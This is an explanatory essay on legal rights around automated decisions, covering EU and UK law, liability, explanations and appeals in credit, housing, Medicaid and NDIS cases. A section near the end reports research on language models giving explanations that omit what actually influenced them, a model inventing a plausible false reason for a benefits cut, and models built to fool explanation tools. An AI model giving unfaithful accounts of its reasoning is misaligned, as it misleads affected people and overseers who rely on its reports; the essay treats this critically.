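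The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

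SafeRent, like SCHUFA, argued that its customers made the decisions. The GDPR does not apply to apartment rentals in Massachusetts, but a European vendor in SafeRent's position could legally count as the decision-maker. The SCHUFA ruling is less clear about lenders that also consider salary and employment, so national courts have to judge how strongly each lender relied on the score.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what part employees had played in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that a team of specialists had reviewed each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' involvement was much more than symbolic. In a companion case, the court applied Article 22 to another ride-hailing company, Ola, including its use of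 scores that estimated how likely drivers were to commit fraud.

The court expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done, and did not expect the drivers to prove that the reviewers had done nothing. This was important because the drivers could not have known what happened inside Uber's review team.

### When a human takes the decision outside the rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

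The Act's new test roughly matches the Amsterdam judges' interpretation of "solely", but the Act lets deployers automate more. It keeps the strict conditions mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, a deployer needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

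The UK regulator's guidance on AI makes the test more specific. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to override the system's recommendation, and should weigh it alongside other information instead of applying it routinely. The regulator has also advised that a decision can still count as solely automated when a person's only role is to enter the data. This matters for workers like Australia's home care assessors, who gather the facts but have no say in the resulting decision.

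The table applies the EU rules to several kinds of work, assuming that each decision has serious effects. The courts have not ruled on every kind of work listed.

| What the worker does | Is the decision solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Reads out or posts a finished result | Yes, because she has no influence on it |
| Enters facts, after which software fixes the result | Probably, because she does not decide what the facts lead to |
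| Approves every result after a glance | Probably, following the Uber ruling |
| Refuses almost everyone to whom a vendor gives a low score | The vendor's score can itself be the decision, following SCHUFA |
| Weighs the result with other evidence and can reject it | Usually not |

A decision should therefore still fall under Article 22 when staff only relay it. It falls outside the article when a caseworker really weighs the evidence, which is reasonable because the affected person has already had the human consideration that the article would let her demand. Cases between these two are harder. Poland's job-centre clerks, for example, could reject the computer's profile but rarely did. To tell whether their involvement was a formality, a court would need evidence of how long they spent on each case and what happened to clerks who disagreed with the profile.

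An affected person rarely has this evidence. If a named employee emails her a refusal, she will probably assume that a human made the decision and may never exercise her rights. A deployer can encourage this mistake by signing the message with an employee's name.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider reform of the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which deployers may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An online lender would find it easier to justify automated refusals, but the word "solely" would remain, so disputes over token reviewers would continue.

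### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for public benefits, credit, jobs or emergency care. Article 14 sets duties for the provider, usually the vendor, and Article 26 for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

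Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

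Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

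These duties would rule out a system that nobody at the deployer could overrule, but they do not require that the worker at the counter have that power. A benefits office could appoint two trained supervisors on another floor and still forbid its clerks to change anything. That may be sensible if the clerks can reach the supervisors quickly, but otherwise the affected person will notice no difference from a system that nobody can overrule.

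The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A benefits program that stops payments when a claimant's savings exceed a limit would probably fall outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough that similar software might also fall outside the AI Act.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a European deployer that gives its overseers no authority may breach the GDPR or national law, but not Article 26 of the AI Act.

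### Who has to pay

An affected person who proves that a decision was unlawful still has to find someone who owes her compensation. The worker, the employer and the vendor can each be liable for different things.

In common-law countries such as England and Australia, a worker is personally liable if she breaches a legal duty to the affected person and causes loss. An assessor who carelessly records the wrong disability might be liable, although courts don't recognise a duty of care in every such case. A clerk who accurately passes on a result has usually breached no duty. Claimants seldom sue employees anyway, because employers have more money and are usually insured.

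Employers also have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not always protect the worker. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly injured his father, who was a colleague. The employer's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the driver in the employer's name. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to pursue employees in this way except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct.

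Vicarious liability does little to help a person harmed by a system's mistake, because it requires a wrong by a worker, and the clerk who relayed the mistake has committed none. The employer isn't vicariously liable for the software either, because software is not an employee. The affected person has to show that the employer broke a duty of its own, for example by discriminating, breaking a contract, or buying a system without testing it when the law required care. Mary Louis sued on this basis.

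Under the GDPR, she could claim compensation for distress as well as lost money from the organisation that decided why and how to use her data. If the deployer and the vendor are both responsible for the same harm, she can recover the full amount from either, and they can then divide it between themselves. She cannot normally bring a separate claim against an employee who acted on the deployer's instructions.

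The vendor's contract with the deployer settles many of those shares. An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Suppose a woman wins €10,000 from a deployer whose vendor has promised to indemnify it, but only up to the €6,000 annual licence fee. She still gets €10,000, and the deployer ends up paying €4,000 of it. If instead the deployer has promised to indemnify the vendor, the deployer may have to pay the whole sum even when the fault was in the vendor's formula.

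A vendor's contract may also state that the deployer makes every final decision. This can help the vendor in a dispute with the deployer, but it does not bind the affected person, who never signed it. In SCHUFA, the court looked at what lenders did with the score. A deployer that accepts such a clause but forbids its staff to depart from the score has promised a human decision it does not provide.

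Vendors will face wider liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured by a faulty triage system may have a claim. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the loss of a month's benefits.

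Limits on damages also protect public bodies. In England and Australia, a court can cancel an unlawful decision and order the agency to decide again, but the person is not entitled to damages just because the decision was unlawful. The job seekers whose payments DEWR wrongly stopped have therefore had to rely largely on a government compensation scheme, under which the department that made the mistake also assesses their losses.

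## Reasons the affected person can use

A person who wants a decision corrected has to say what is wrong with it, and she can only do that if the deployer tells her enough. She will usually start by asking the employee who delivered the result. She might want four things, shown here with invented answers about home care.

| What she asks for | A possible answer | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
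| Notice that a system decided | "A computer program set your hours." | Ask for a human to look at her case, if the law allows it |
| How the system works in general | "It sorts people into groups by their illnesses and the help they need." | Object to the rules |
| The reasons for this result | "Your hours fell because the nurse recorded that you can dress alone." | Correct a wrong fact or a mistake in the calculation |
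| What would have changed it | "If you needed help with dressing, you would have kept your hours." | Judge whether an objection is worth making |

Notice is the easiest of these to give, but a person who receives only notice still doesn't know what to complain about. Mary Louis knew from the first email that a screening service had scored her, but knowing this didn't help her.

The other information she needs depends on her objection. Louis thought her credit history counted for too much, so a general description of the SafeRent Score would have helped her by showing that it ignored her housing voucher. A tenant with someone else's eviction on her record needs the reasons for her own result, because no description of the formula would reveal the mix-up. If she also knows what would have changed the result, she can tell whether removing the eviction would get her the apartment.

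*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, Europe's main federation of consumer groups, includes legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that what people need to see depends on their other rights. Someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to know which factors affected the decision.

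### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for caregivers to visit disabled people at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016 a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care the state should pay for, according to The Markup (2020). After that, someone still visited and asked questions, but the state used an algorithm to set the hours from the answers.

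The algorithm was a fixed set of rules arranged like a flowchart. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Lecher (2018) reported that only about 60 of the answers affected the result. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours of care a month.

*The People vs Artificial Intelligence*, by Hope K, reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in the small town of Cash who has cerebral palsy, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. He lost more than three hours a day. Tech Policy Press reported that the change cut hours for nearly half of the people on the programme.

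Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, told Lecher that when people asked the nurses to explain the cuts, the nurses blamed the computer. The nurses probably had no better answer. Feldstein wrote in *Automating Medical Mayhem* (2018) that even the state officials who had introduced the algorithm could not easily explain the cuts.

De Liban took the state to federal court over cuts to the care of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. In court, he asked Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped develop the algorithm, to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the state had used the wrong calculation and said it would restore Jacobs's hours.

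The case exposed two problems with how the vendor's software counted medical conditions. It used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. It also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. The vendor's president accepted that this was the company's error. Fries disputed that leaving out diabetes was an error, because New York used the same version, but he estimated that the omission had counted against about 19% of the people on the programme.

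A general description of the algorithm would not have revealed the cerebral palsy mistake, because it would have described the rules Fries's group designed, not the ones the software applied. To find the error in Jacobs's case, someone had to work through one person's calculation step by step. De Liban told the court that getting that far had taken hundreds of hours of work, which few people who need help getting out of bed could do alone.

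The federal judge, D.P. Marshall Jr., found fault with how the state had introduced the system. The state then began giving people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. These lists brought people much closer to knowing the reasons for their results, but didn't show which change had led to the cut in their hours.

Ledgerwood and others also sued in state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average. A judge temporarily stopped the cuts, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order on 9 November 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The justices agreed that the cuts would do irreparable harm and upheld the finding that the claimants were likely to win. They also held that the claimants did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing. In May 2018 the state trial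 judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the algorithm because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

These rulings were mostly about procedure. None of them settled how much care anyone needed, and the nurses did not get their discretion back. A rule can be very harsh even if a nurse can explain it in one sentence. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the advocates' own account, describes the replacement system as technically simpler but still algorithmic, and reports that it found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

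### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the courts call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked the agency how it had assessed her, it said it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

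An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough to CK. The agency told her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its explanation.

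The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR required all this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions, because they can't effectively contest them without one. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how. The judges did not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to do this, but they also thought a complex formula would be an inadequate explanation, since it would be neither concise nor easy to understand.

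The agency therefore owed CK the reasons for her own result. If the score it showed her differed from the one behind the refusal, it had to explain the difference too. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

A weakness of that suggestion is that many different changes could have got CK the contract, and the company can choose which to mention. If either a higher income or a different address would have been enough, the company will probably tell her about the income, even though the address might give her stronger grounds for complaint.

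The duty to give reasons fell on the agency because it had calculated the score, and since *SCHUFA* a score can itself count as the decision. An employee in a phone shop can't give a customer those reasons, but he can tell her which company has them. CK waited more than five years after her first win in court to learn what the agency had to tell her, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to her case.

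### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

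The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help someone whose caseworker had the final say but relied heavily on a score. The deployer must give her the explanation and can't simply refer her to the vendor. But Article 86 doesn't expressly require the deployer to tell her what would have changed the result. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, which is why AlgoSoc expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

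Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The current text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amendment postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties did not change that date. It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because the rules that classify systems for benefits, credit and hiring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system before then. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists.

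Older systems may remain outside the Act for longer. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A woman whose benefits office bought its system in 2025 might therefore have to rely on the GDPR or national law until then.

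BEUC wants the EU to publish guidelines telling deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse. The first proposal would probably do more good, because many people will never ask for an explanation, particularly if they don't know that an AI system was involved.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must send her an adverse-action notice with the specific main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. The lender cannot say only that she fell below the minimum score or did not meet its internal standards.

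These notices are short. Regulators consider a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how or why each reason counted against her. She may therefore not learn what would have changed the result. If the reason given is "length of residence", for example, she may not know whether to apply again in six months or in five years.

Renting an apartment generally does not count as credit, so landlords usually fall outside this law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a landlord refuses an applicant because of a screening report. The landlord must name the company that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The landlord must also tell her that the company did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. But the Act does not require the landlord, who made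 the decision, to write a full account of its reasons.

This helps explain why WinnResidential's letter about Mikhail Arroyo named the vendor and said the vendor had not made the decision. Such a notice helps an applicant whose report contains someone else's debts, but a free copy of the report would not have told Louis how much each fact counted.

### Objections to giving reasons

Companies often object that an explanation would give away a trade secret. Austrian law used to generally let them refuse access on this ground, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance for every case. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the affected person may see.

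This protects the formula, but a person may need a judge's help to learn what an employee should have been able to tell her. Most explanations shouldn't expose the formula. A nurse who tells a man that he lost hours of care because of his answer about bathing has revealed very little of the algorithm. American lenders have listed their main reasons for denying credit for decades and still keep their scoring formulas secret. Australia's health department published information about its home care algorithm after withholding it for eleven months.

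Detailed explanations could also teach people to cheat. If applicants know that needing help with bathing qualifies them for twenty hours of care a week, some will exaggerate. This concern is serious in fraud detection, where a precise explanation could show a criminal what to avoid next time. During an investigation, a deployer can reasonably withhold some details from the suspect and give them to an independent reviewer instead.

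The objection that applicants will game the system if they know the reasons is weaker when the assessor can check their answers, or when applicants can only improve their results by doing something the deployer wants. A lender, for example, should be pleased if a refused applicant pays off her debts. Secrecy also doesn't prevent everyone from gaming the system. Poland's job-centre clerks worked out which interview answers produced which profile, and an applicant with an experienced adviser can often do the same, while an honest applicant without one has to guess.

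The hardest objection to answer is that an explanation may not describe how the model reached its result. A fixed-rule program can record each rule it applies. With a large learned model, developers often use a second program that varies the inputs slightly, measures how the result changes, and estimates which facts mattered most. These estimates can be wrong, and two methods can pick different facts for the same person.

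Someone can also manipulate explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built models that discriminated by race on real data but did not on the artificial cases that two popular explanation programs generate. The programs then listed harmless factors as the main reasons for the models' decisions.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, organisations should avoid this problem by using models that people can read directly. She thinks they often lose little or no accuracy. This is good advice for a home care programme that uses about 60 answers, but it may not suit a hospital system that analyses scans.

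Even when nobody can interpret how a model works, a deployer can find out what would have changed a result by altering one fact, keeping the rest, and rerunning the same version. If the woman would have kept her benefits with $500 less in savings, that is a fact about the model, not an estimate. It doesn't fully explain the decision, but she can check her savings against it.

### When a language model writes the explanation

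A deployer may want a language model to turn a result into a few friendly sentences for staff to read out. The model can do this well if it receives the true reasons and only has to reword them. If it receives only the client's file and the final number of hours, it has to guess the reasons. Its explanation will usually sound plausible anyway, because it learned from a great deal of text in which people explain such decisions.

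Suppose a program with Arkansas's coding mistake cuts the hours of a man with cerebral palsy. Because he recently got a new wheelchair, the language model writes, "Your hours have gone down because your mobility has improved." This sounds sensible, and the call-centre agent who reads it out has no way to know that it is false. He spends weeks collecting letters from his doctor about his mobility, which had nothing to do with the cut, and nobody checks the coding. He would have been better off if the agent had said she didn't know.

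A language model that makes the decision itself can also give a false reason for it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then often chose the first option when it was wrong. They explained their choices but almost never mentioned the pattern that had influenced them.

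Later models that reason at length before answering have shown the same problem. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint hidden in a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention what influenced their answers more often, but a deployer can't assume so without testing its own system.

People also give reasons that were not their real ones. Before 2016, a nurse in Arkansas might have cut a man's hours because she found him rude, and then written that he was managing well. But he could have questioned her, and if he convinced her, she could have changed the hours. An agent who reads out a script can answer a follow-up question only by asking the language model for another plausible explanation.

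European law gives people a good argument against invented reasons, because a company has to explain the procedure it actually applied. American lenders likewise have to give the factors they actually considered. A well-written letter that gives the wrong reason meets neither standard, but the person who receives it will rarely be able to prove the reason is wrong.

The deployer can test this much more easily than she can. In the wheelchair example, it could restore the man's old mobility answers and run the program again. If his hours stayed at the lower number, the explanation would be false. The deployer could run the same test on a few hundred past cases before any employee reads such a script to a client. It could also show staff the recorded facts and calculation next to the model's wording. An agent who sees that the man's mobility answers haven't changed since last year has a good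 reason not to read out the sentence about the wheelchair.

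## Appeals and reviews

A man who learns why his care hours fell still needs someone who can restore them. Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and get it changed. A deployer that explains every result still offers very little contestability if the people who hear objections can't change the results.

The GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but specifies little of the procedure. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that developers should plan for challenges from the start, an approach called "contestability by design". For example, if a program overwrites old answers, a reviewer can't check which answers it used. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, draws together later proposals, including tools that let outsiders examine a system.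 An advocacy group that sees fifty refusals may notice a pattern that an applicant couldn't see from a single case.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed an American right of this kind in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They compared existing procedures by how precisely the law specifies the steps and whether it states the grounds on which a challenger should win. American credit-card law provides both precise steps and grounds for billing errors. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

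### Disputing a fact, a calculation or a rule

Who can help an affected person depends on what she thinks went wrong. Here she is a woman whose home care hours have fallen.

| Her objection | Example | Who can usually put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a wrong fact | The assessor recorded that she can dress alone, and she can't | Anyone with permission to correct the record and rerun the calculation |
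| The system misapplied the rule | The rule gives extra hours for cerebral palsy, but the software left them out | An internal reviewer or tribunal that can see the calculation and replace the result |
| The rule itself is wrong | The rule gives no extra hours for epilepsy | Whoever wrote the rule, or a court if the rule is unlawful |

Mary Louis objected to a rule, so a screening company that only corrected mistakes in its reports could not have helped her.

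If the rule allows exceptions, a reviewer can make one for her without changing the rule for anyone else. In merits review, an official or tribunal decides the whole case again and may reach a different result on the same facts. A court, by contrast, might strike down the epilepsy rule as unlawful without deciding how many hours she should get.

Reviewers can't easily tell whether a learned model misapplied a rule or applied a bad one, because nobody wrote the rule down. If the model gives someone too few hours of care, it may be doing what it learned in training. The reviewer therefore needs a standard from outside the model, such as the amount of care the law entitles that person to.

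### What a review needs

A reviewer must be able to replace the original decision with a new one. Suppose an 80-year-old man loses ten hours of help a week and asks for a review. If the reviewer can only recommend a change or send the case back, he again depends on the people who cut his hours. Sending the case back can be sensible when the agency needs to gather more facts, but the reviewer should then be able to tell the agency which mistake to avoid.

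The reviewer also has to consider evidence that the assessor never saw. The person appealing may have been diagnosed with Parkinson's disease a week after the interview, and a reviewer who reads only the old file will probably reach the same result.

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and whose career does not depend on the ruling. A reviewer inside the agency can often fix an obvious mistake within days, much faster than a tribunal. But that reviewer works for the managers who chose the system, so anyone whose appeal is rejected also needs to be able to appeal to an outside body.

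If a review has no deadline, the agency can avoid losing it by not answering. The law can treat a missed deadline as a refusal, which gives the applicant a decision to appeal.

A person who appeals also needs help while waiting for a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because people with no other income can't wait for a later one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed what the person would lose, how likely a mistake was, and what the extra procedure would cost the government. Under that test, evidence that a system often makes mistakes is a reason to keep paying people until someone has heard their appeals.

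Continuing payments during an appeal costs money when the appeal fails, and agencies struggle to recover it from poor people. If they demand repayment, some people with good cases will be too afraid to appeal. In other cases there is no existing benefit to continue, and few landlords would have kept an apartment empty while Louis disputed her score.

### Disability budgets that staff could not change

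Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, already use software to draft participants' plans, but they can amend the drafts before approving them.

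In November 2025, managers briefed several hundred NDIA staff in Queensland on a new process for setting participants' budgets, which Lyons (2025) described in the Guardian article *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*. An assessor would interview the participant and enter the answers in a tool called I-CAN, which records how much support someone needs. A program would then turn the assessment into a budget. An NDIA official called a delegate would approve the plan but could not change the amount. A director told staff that the budget was "not a recommendation", and that a delegate could only accept the assessment behind it or ask for a new one.

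The new system would limit appeals in the same way. Under the existing system, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal agencies' decisions, could change a participant's plan itself. Desmond Lee, the manager who ran the briefing, said that under the new system it could order another assessment, but only the NDIA could carry it out. The tribunal received 7,132 new NDIS cases in the year to June 2025, 76% more than the year before, and the NDIA's decision changed in 73% of them.

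NDIA executives confirmed to senators that most participants would no longer be able to appeal their total funding to any outside body (Lyons, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*, 2025). The year before, Parliament had passed the legislation that allowed this, a health department official added, according to the Catholic news site CathNews.

The NDIA expected the new method to reduce human error, treat people more consistently and spare them the cost of collecting medical reports. A spokesperson also said, "It is not an automated system," because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. That fairly describes the interview, but the step from the interview to the budget is automated.

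In People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, twelve disability organisations argued that people would struggle to challenge flawed assumptions if the tribunal could only send them back to the original decision-maker. The organisations wanted people to be able to challenge the budget itself, both inside the NDIA and at the tribunal.

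The government replied that nobody was losing the right to a review. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), a participant can still ask for an internal review and then go to the tribunal. The reviewer checks whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate followed the budget rules. The tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the delegate, with the same powers and bound by the same rules.

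The delegate has no power over the formula. Suppose a woman has seizures at night and needs 26 hours of support a week. Her assessor records the seizures correctly, but the formula gives them too little weight and produces a budget for 20 hours. The delegate finds no mistake in the answers. An internal reviewer runs the formula again and gets 20. At the tribunal, a neurologist explains why she needs 26 hours, and the members believe him and order a new assessment. The new assessor records the same seizures, and the formula again gives 20.

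Everyone in this example followed the rules. Any of them could have caught a wrong answer or an arithmetic mistake, but none could act on her objection to the formula. Appealing is also risky, because a replacement assessment can lower her budget. Australia's aged care reviews seem to have a similar weakness, since the department reads its rules as allowing only the funding level set by the algorithm.

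A tribunal that could award any amount would bring back some of the inconsistency the government wants to remove. It would also spend money that other participants need. But the tribunal could be allowed to depart from the formula only when the result plainly fails to meet a person's needs, and only if it published its reasons. The minister could then see where the formula was going wrong and change it for everyone.

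### What the 2026 legislation provides

Parliament passed further changes to the NDIS on 19 August 2026, and they became law the next day (NDIA, 2026). The tribunal did not get the narrower power. It must follow the method that the minister's rules will set for turning an assessment into a budget. Under that method, the amount set may be below the actual cost of a support, and what the scheme pays for it may be capped, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026).

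If the tribunal orders a replacement assessment, an NDIA employee, a consultant engaged by the NDIA or someone named in the rules must carry it out. The rules could therefore name independent assessors, but the law doesn't require them to. The rules will also list what information an assessor must consider or ignore, which will determine how much a new medical report can help.

The law is better on deadlines. A participant can ask the NDIA to reassess her plan after a significant and lasting change, such as losing the relative who cared for her. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), a request that the NDIA has not decided within 90 days counts as refused. She can then seek a review, but three months is still a long time to go without the care her relative provided.

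A separate part of the law lets the NDIA's chief executive use computer programs to make certain decisions. It treats those decisions as the chief executive's own, so people keep any right of review they would have had if a human had decided, but they gain no new one. The chief executive may replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new one. If the program wrongly rejected a man's claim in March, for example, the new decision can take effect from March. He can complain and ask for this, but he has no right to it.

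The power to replace a computer's decision does not yet cover the new budgets. The law lists the provisions that programs may handle, mainly those on payment claims and one part of the older kind of plan. The NDIA processes more than 660,000 claims a day, more than people could check. The minister can add the budget provisions later, but the department said it had to do more work on the planning process first.

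Anderson (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told senators that the power would help repair errors but did not excuse the NDIA from deciding lawfully in the first place. As Ombudsman, he finalised 1,733 complaints about the NDIA in 2024–25. About 12% concerned its internal reviews, including how it carried out the tribunal's decisions, so even people who win an appeal can have trouble getting the decision carried out.

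Adults will start moving to the new budgets in April 2027, and the NDIA expects to finish moving everyone by December 2030. In *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), published in August, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was still asking the public when a participant should get a replacement assessment, and it promised the budget calculations and draft rules for later in the year. According to the department's *NDIS rules* (2026), the final rules will set out the calculations in detail. The woman with seizures could then see exactly how the formula produced 20 hours, which would help her campaign for a better formula but would not help her win her case.

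### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best-known appeal figures come from America's private Medicare Advantage plans, which often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. In 2024 the insurers received nearly 53 million requests and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Of the 2024 appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part.

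That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 successes. Roughly 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. It says that appeals remained rare, but the latest precise figure for the share of denials appealed is still 11.5%. The increase in the denial rate from 7.7% to 12% doesn't show that insurers became stricter, because the newer figure comes from a different dataset and excludes urgent requests. *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*, from Becker's, also points out that insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of requests behind them.

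None of these figures measures denials by AI. Insurers don't have to report why they denied a request or whether an algorithm was involved, and a denial may follow a program's recommendation or a nurse's discovery that a form is missing. According to an earlier KFF analysis, the federal agency in charge of Medicare has not collected the figures by type of service either, so researchers can't separate out rehabilitation, where naviHealth used nH Predict. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, denied 22.9% of a far smaller number of requests in 2024, so a high denial rate doesn't prove that a private insurer's algorithm is responsible.

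The share of successful appeals does not measure how often insurers are wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An insurer may also approve a scan on appeal because the doctor has sent a missing record, even though the first refusal was reasonable on the evidence available. The families suing UnitedHealth overlooked this when they alleged that the nH Predict algorithm was wrong 90% of the time, a figure based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed.

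### The errors that nobody appeals

Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If a tenth of the people affected appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 80 errors and the other 920 stand.

The share of errors that appeals correct is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal multiplied by the share of those who win. If 1,000 people are wrongly treated, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of those win, appeals correct 80 errors, or 8%. Perfect reviewers would still leave 900 errors. If twice as many people appealed to the same imperfect reviewers, 840 would remain. To correct half of the errors at an 80% success rate, 625 people would have to appeal.

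The agency can't work out its error rate from the appeals it loses. If the system had made 2,000 errors and only one in twenty of the people affected had appealed, the agency would still have received 100 appeals and lost 80, leaving 1,920 errors uncorrected. Some people also appeal correct decisions. If 25 of them did so in the original example and none succeeded, the agency would lose 80 of 125 appeals, or 64%, although only 10% of its decisions were wrong. The tribunal's 73% for NDIS cases is also consistent with either a high error rate or a fairly low one.

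A better way to find out is to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. In the original example, a sample of 300 would contain about 27 errors, which would suggest that roughly 900 people received a wrong decision and did not appeal.

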